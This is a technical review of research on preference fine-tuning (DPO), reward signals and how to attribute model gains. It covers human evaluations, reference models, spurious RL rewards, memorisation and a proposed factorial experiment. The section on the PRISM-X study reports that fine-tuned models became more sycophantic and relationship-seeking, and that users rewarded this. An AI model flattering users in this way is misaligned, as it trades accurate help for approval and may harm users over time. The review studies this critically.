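Most of these scores come from benchmarks or judge models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge the models instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on ratings from PRISM, an earlier project in which 1,500 people in 75 countries compared answers from 21 models. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to the original model, the fine-tuned one, a fine-tuned version personalised to each participant, and a version personalised only through its prompt. Participants didn't know which model they were talking to.

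The participants preferred the fine-tuned models. After seeing one answer from each model, they had 1.31 times the odds of choosing the model trained on everyone's ratings over the original, and 1.46 times the odds of choosing the personalised model over the original. After whole conversations, they rated the two models 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original, respectively, on a 100-point scale. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the pooled ratings, and personalisation added little.

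Much of that benefit was associated with length. The fine-tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, even though the PRISM researchers had told the 21 models to stay under 50 words so that length wouldn't distort the ratings. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, 49 extra characters would correspond to about 1.25 times the odds, close to the 1.31 that Kirk and colleagues observed for the pooled model. When they adjusted for length, that model's advantage shrank sharply, although the personalised model kept a significant one. The adjustment may overcorrect, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

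Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits, and estimated how each trait related to people's ratings, controlling for length.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit of trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

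The fourth trait, taking clear positions, fell slightly and had no detectable relation to the ratings. Sycophancy means excessive agreement and flattery, and relationship-seeking means presenting the model as a companion instead of a tool. The last column is the product of the two before it. It is only a rough estimate of each trait's contribution, because the figures come from separate regressions and show associations, not causes. By this estimate, sycophancy and relationship-seeking together account for nearly as much of the higher ratings as more specific content does.

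The fine-tuned models improved in the sense that people liked them better. But someone who collects preferences to make a model more helpful would probably not want more flattery, and Kirk and colleagues warn that traits people reward in a short conversation may harm them over time. An automatic judge would be unlikely to catch this problem. When GPT-4o played the role of the participants, it rewarded length and sycophancy about as much as they did. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not for sycophancy.

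### The reference stayed fixed

The evidence that preference data matters is strong, but none of these studies varied the reference model. Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important of four components of training, and the reference model isn't one of them. If a reference model contributes equally to every policy in a comparison, its contribution cancels out, however large it is.

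The pull towards the reference was also substantial in these experiments. Pan, Cai and colleagues used ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, and Geng and colleagues used length-normalised DPO with $\beta$ at 5 or 10, far above the value in the seven-reference experiment. Their results therefore include any effect the reference had on the pairs' weights.

The sizes of the effects also don't show that the data supplies "the vast majority" of the signal. Replacing low-quality chosen answers with the best ones changed the win rate by 10.7 points, while replacing only the reference in the Pre-DPO experiments changed it by as much as 9.8 points on the same benchmark. These are large effects picked from different set-ups, and the Pre-DPO effect also partly reflects the data, since both references had trained on the policy's own pairs.

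The value of a dataset depends on the starting model too. Pan, Cai and colleagues replaced one answer in 10% of their pairs with the best of eight answers the SFT model had written. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were mediocre. The added answers are part of the preference data, but they come from the starting model, so a different model would have produced different ones.

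## Can the gain be divided between starting model, reference and data?

Wu and Echarghaoui's statement that most of the fine-tuning signal comes from the preference data assumes that an improvement can be divided into shares, one for each source. This works if each source adds the same amount regardless of the others. But if a better reference helps more when the data is also better, the size of each share depends on the method used to divide the gain.

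### Four scores and several answers

Suppose a developer trains four policies, combining a weak or strong reference with weak or strong preference data. The scores are invented.

| | Weak data | Strong data | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reference | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Strong reference | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Gain from reference | 2 | 8 | |

Improving both the reference and the data raises the score by 14 points. A developer who upgrades the data first will credit 6 points to the data and 8 to the reference. One who upgrades the reference first will credit 2 points to the reference and 12 to the data. The data's share of the gain is therefore either 43% or 86%, depending on the order, and "most of the signal comes from the data" is true only when the reference is upgraded first.

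The counts differ because the separate gains, 6 from the data and 2 from the reference, add up to only 8. The other 6 points are an interaction, which appears only when both sources are strong. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value from game theory, 9 points for the data and 5 for the reference. This method treats both sources alike, and the shares always add up to the total. But splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and splitting it in proportion to the separate gains would give 10.5 and 3.5.

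The shares also depend on which weak data and weak reference are used. If the weak data were worse, so that the two policies trained on it scored 4 and 6, the data's average share would be 15 of 20 points, or 75% instead of 64%, even with the same references and strong data. An experiment that compares very different datasets and very similar references will therefore tend to show that the data matters most. Adding the starting model as a third source would mean eight policies to compare and six possible orders to average over.

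### Adding one model's fine-tuning to another

Log-probabilities are simpler than scores in this respect. In the formula for the best policy, the log-odds between two answers are the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$, with no interaction. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used this to combine the pretraining of one model with the fine-tuning of another. For each possible next token, their method computes

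$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\mathrm{large}} + \big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{chat}}^{\mathrm{small}} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\mathrm{small}}\big)$$

and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. The bracket contains what fine-tuning changed in the small model. Any fine-tuned model is the best policy for some reward with its base model as the reference, and at $\beta = 1$ the bracket is that reward. Rescaling at every token is an approximation, because the exact formula applies to whole answers.

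Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Only the large base model has stored his birthplace, but it might reply with a year. The small chat model has learned to reply with a place. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small chat | Chat ÷ base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
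| Correct city | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Wrong city | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 0.12 |
| Year of birth | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The experiments used Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models, with 256 prompts from each of two datasets. GPT-4 scored the answers for helpfulness and factual accuracy. Combining a large base model with a small model's fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large chat models. Combining a small base model with a large model's fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness.

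The factual scores are rough. GPT-4 found errors in about half of 100 answers, but it agreed with paid annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained one. When Mitchell and colleagues carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of cases. The 70% share also depends on the order of counting, because pretraining's contribution is measured before the fine-tuning gets larger.

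In these combinations the large base model serves as the reference in the formula, and it evidently contributes facts as well as fluency. That is consistent with the reference being a quality target, but it doesn't show that training would pass on the same facts. The method involves no training and uses all three models at every token, whereas DPO uses only the reference's margins on the training pairs. It also can't separate the reference's contribution from the starting model's, because in ordinary fine-tuning the base model would usually be both.

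The fine-tuning part isn't purely preference data either, because the Llama 1 and Falcon chat models had only supervised training on conversations, while Llama 2's had also been through RLHF. In a further experiment, Mitchell and colleagues isolated preference pairs by training two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with DPO, one on helpfulness pairs and the other on harmlessness pairs. By mixing the two log-ratios in different proportions, they could trade one quality against the other without further training. Using the 70-billion-parameter base model improved the whole range of trade-offs. At least some of what a model learns from preference pairs can therefore be separated from that model and used with another.

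### When supervised fine-tuning is weak

Most papers measure the gain from preference training as the improvement over the SFT model, so the measured gain depends on how good that model is. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines a common recipe in which GPT-3.5 writes the answers for supervised fine-tuning and the stronger GPT-4 then labels the preference pairs.

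With this recipe, DPO raised win rates by more than 10 points over supervised fine-tuning for most of the base models tested. But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts, with no preference training, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning and labelled the pairs, adding DPO gave little or no improvement. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain from AI feedback came almost entirely from using a weak teacher for supervised fine-tuning.

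In this case the two stages are partly substitutes. Suppose a model scores 10 with neither good SFT answers nor preference training, 20 with either one alone, and 21 with both. Whichever improvement is counted first adds 10 points, and the other adds 1. A paper that starts from a weak SFT model always counts the preference data first. A stronger SFT model usually provides a better reference too, as in Li and colleagues' choice of checkpoint.

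GPT-4 was also the judge in these experiments, which may have favoured policies that imitate its style. Repeating the experiments with Claude gave the same pattern, but one model still wrote the answers, labelled the pairs and judged the results. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending the conclusion to human feedback, because people may recognise good answers that they wouldn't take the trouble to write. A weak teacher can't explain every gain, since delta learning improved a model already trained on strong answers.

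In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B each on preference pairs built from its own answers, then swapped the datasets to complete a two-by-two comparison. The table shows win rates against an older GPT-3 model.

| Policy | Pairs with Llama's answers | Pairs with Mistral's answers | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 | 2.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 | 2.6 |
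| Gain from model | 23.5 | 23.5 | |

These effects add up exactly, so the model accounts for 23.5 of the 26.1 points, or 90%, whatever order the effects are counted in. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that most of the signal comes from the data, because the two datasets were very similar. They shared a prompt source and a labeler, and in the paper's usual set-up one answer in every pair came from the teacher. But the models differed in everything they had learned during pretraining, and each served as both starting model and reference.

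The lack of an interaction is also uncertain. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the standard error of the interaction is about 3.4 points if the errors are independent. Even an interaction of 6 points, as in the invented example, could have gone undetected.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Replacing a training signal with noise is another way to find out what it contributes. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program normally rewards correct answers. They instead gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

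Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for matching a wrong solution by 24.1. The random and wrong-solution rewards mostly had no effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse.

The random rewards shouldn't favour any answer on average, because the algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. But GRPO also clips its updates, which stops it from rewarding a token further once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 can't reach it, because the limit would be 1.02. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthens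 whatever the model already tends to do.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. After training with spurious rewards, it did so in over 90%, and the answers with code were correct much more often. Making the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although results varied widely between runs.

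This model can gain 21.4 points without information about which answers are right, but those points aren't necessarily part of the 29.1 it gained with correct rewards. The two runs improved in partly different ways. With correct rewards, the use of code first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Subtracting one gain from the other therefore doesn't show that correct rewards contributed only 7.7 points.

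### Had the model seen the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers the simpler explanation that Qwen had memorised many of the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, both rates were zero.

They then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. This supports the memorisation account, but arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, and the reward in this test gave partial credit for close answers. Shao and colleagues' own results also support the memorisation account. Random rewards added 10.2 points on a 2024 competition,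 while on the 2025 edition, written after the models' training cutoff, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, each edition has only 30 problems.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the same base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, a meaningless prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did.

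Later papers disagree about how far the effect extends. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, which they say contamination alone can't explain. They also argue that clipping mainly makes the model more confident, rather than supplying a useful learning signal. They cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes did harm. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) returns to memorisation and traces it to particular layers of the model.

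In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues keep the clipping explanation but say in the abstract that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without any genuine improvement in capability. It is still unclear how much of the effect comes from memorised answers, how much comes from useful habits of reasoning, and whether it occurs reliably outside the Qwen family. But random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever the mechanism, the correct answers must have come from what the model already knew.

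### Shuffled preference labels

These experiments use rewards that a program can check, and their results don't carry over directly to preference data. DPO has no clipping and generates no answers during training. An equivalent control for DPO would keep the same preference pairs but pick at random which answer in each pair is labelled as chosen.

When the labels cancel out, DPO pulls the policy's margins towards those of the reference. If the reference is a copy of the starting model, the policy should hardly change. Any large gain in such a run would have to come from the training procedure rather than the preferences.

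If the reference is a different model, the same control tests the reference directly. The random labels contribute nothing, so any improvement beyond that of the first run must come from the reference's margins. The experimenter should include every pair twice, once in each order, so that the policy can't memorise the coin tosses. The test also needs a reasonably large $\beta$.

Several papers have run related controls. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) compares DPO on the original labels with DPO on reversed ones, to check that an effect depends on the direction of the preferences. Reversed labels contain as much information as the originals, so this control can't show what happens when the labels contain none. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) comes closer with a method that weights answers by human preference. It randomly reassigned the weights among answers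 to the same prompt 40 times, and the real weights increased the preference margin more than any of the reassignments. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) also uses a shuffled-label control, but only for its own training method and not for the DPO runs it compares.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped a random share of the labels in a DPO dataset. Reward accuracy for a 2.8-billion-parameter model fell from 63.3% with the original labels to 57.0% with 40% of them flipped. Flipping 40% leaves a fifth of the original net preference, yet the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing. The test did not go as far as flipping 50%, which would have left no information in the labels, and reward accuracy doesn't measure whether the policy's own answers got worse.

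### An experiment that varies all three

To separate the sources, an experimenter would have to use a factorial design, varying the starting model, the reference and the dataset independently and training a policy for every combination. A small version might look like this, with all the models built from the same base so that differences between model families don't affect the result.

| Source | Versions |
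|---|---|
| Starting model | A weaker and a stronger SFT model |
| Reference | An ordinary SFT model; a copy with extra training in mathematics; a copy with extra safety training; a copy made less fluent |
| Preference data | Pairs with good answers; pairs with mediocre answers to the same prompts; the good pairs with shuffled labels |

Each reference should have a different known strength, such as mathematics or safety, and the experimenter should confirm this before training any policies. If the policy trained against the mathematics reference is better at mathematics, and the one trained against the safety reference is better at safety, that would be evidence that specific skills pass from reference to policy, because one reference being better overall couldn't explain both results. Every dataset has to include both mathematics and safety prompts, because a DPO reference can only reweight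 what the pairs contain.

The experimenter also has to tune $\beta$ separately for each combination, because the best value depends on the reference. Each combination should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the final scores should come from prompts not used for tuning. Publishing the scores at every $\beta$ would show whether the choice of reference matters only when $\beta$ is large.

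This design has 24 combinations. Trying six values of $\beta$ for each combination and then training its best setting with five new random seeds takes 264 runs. That is realistic for a policy with half a billion parameters but takes a lot of compute for one with 8 billion.

Every policy should generate text, and separate tests should measure the policy's coherence and skill. For coherence, judges could check whether an answer is grammatical, stays on topic and ends where it should, without considering whether it is right. For skill, a program could check the mathematics, and safety tests could count harmful answers and needless refusals. A single win rate would combine all of these, so a policy that became less fluent but better at mathematics might seem not to have changed.

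Finally, the experimenter should decide in advance how small a difference between references counts as no difference. With a margin of 2 points, two references would count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between the policies trained with them lay between −2 and +2. A non-significant difference would not be enough to show equivalence.

Meeting this standard takes thousands of test questions. Suppose both policies are equally accurate and answer about half the questions correctly. An 80% chance of showing equivalence then requires about 10,700 questions per policy if the two answer different questions. If they answer the same questions and exactly one policy is right on 10% of them, about 2,100 are enough. Both figures ignore the variation between training runs, which more questions can't reduce.
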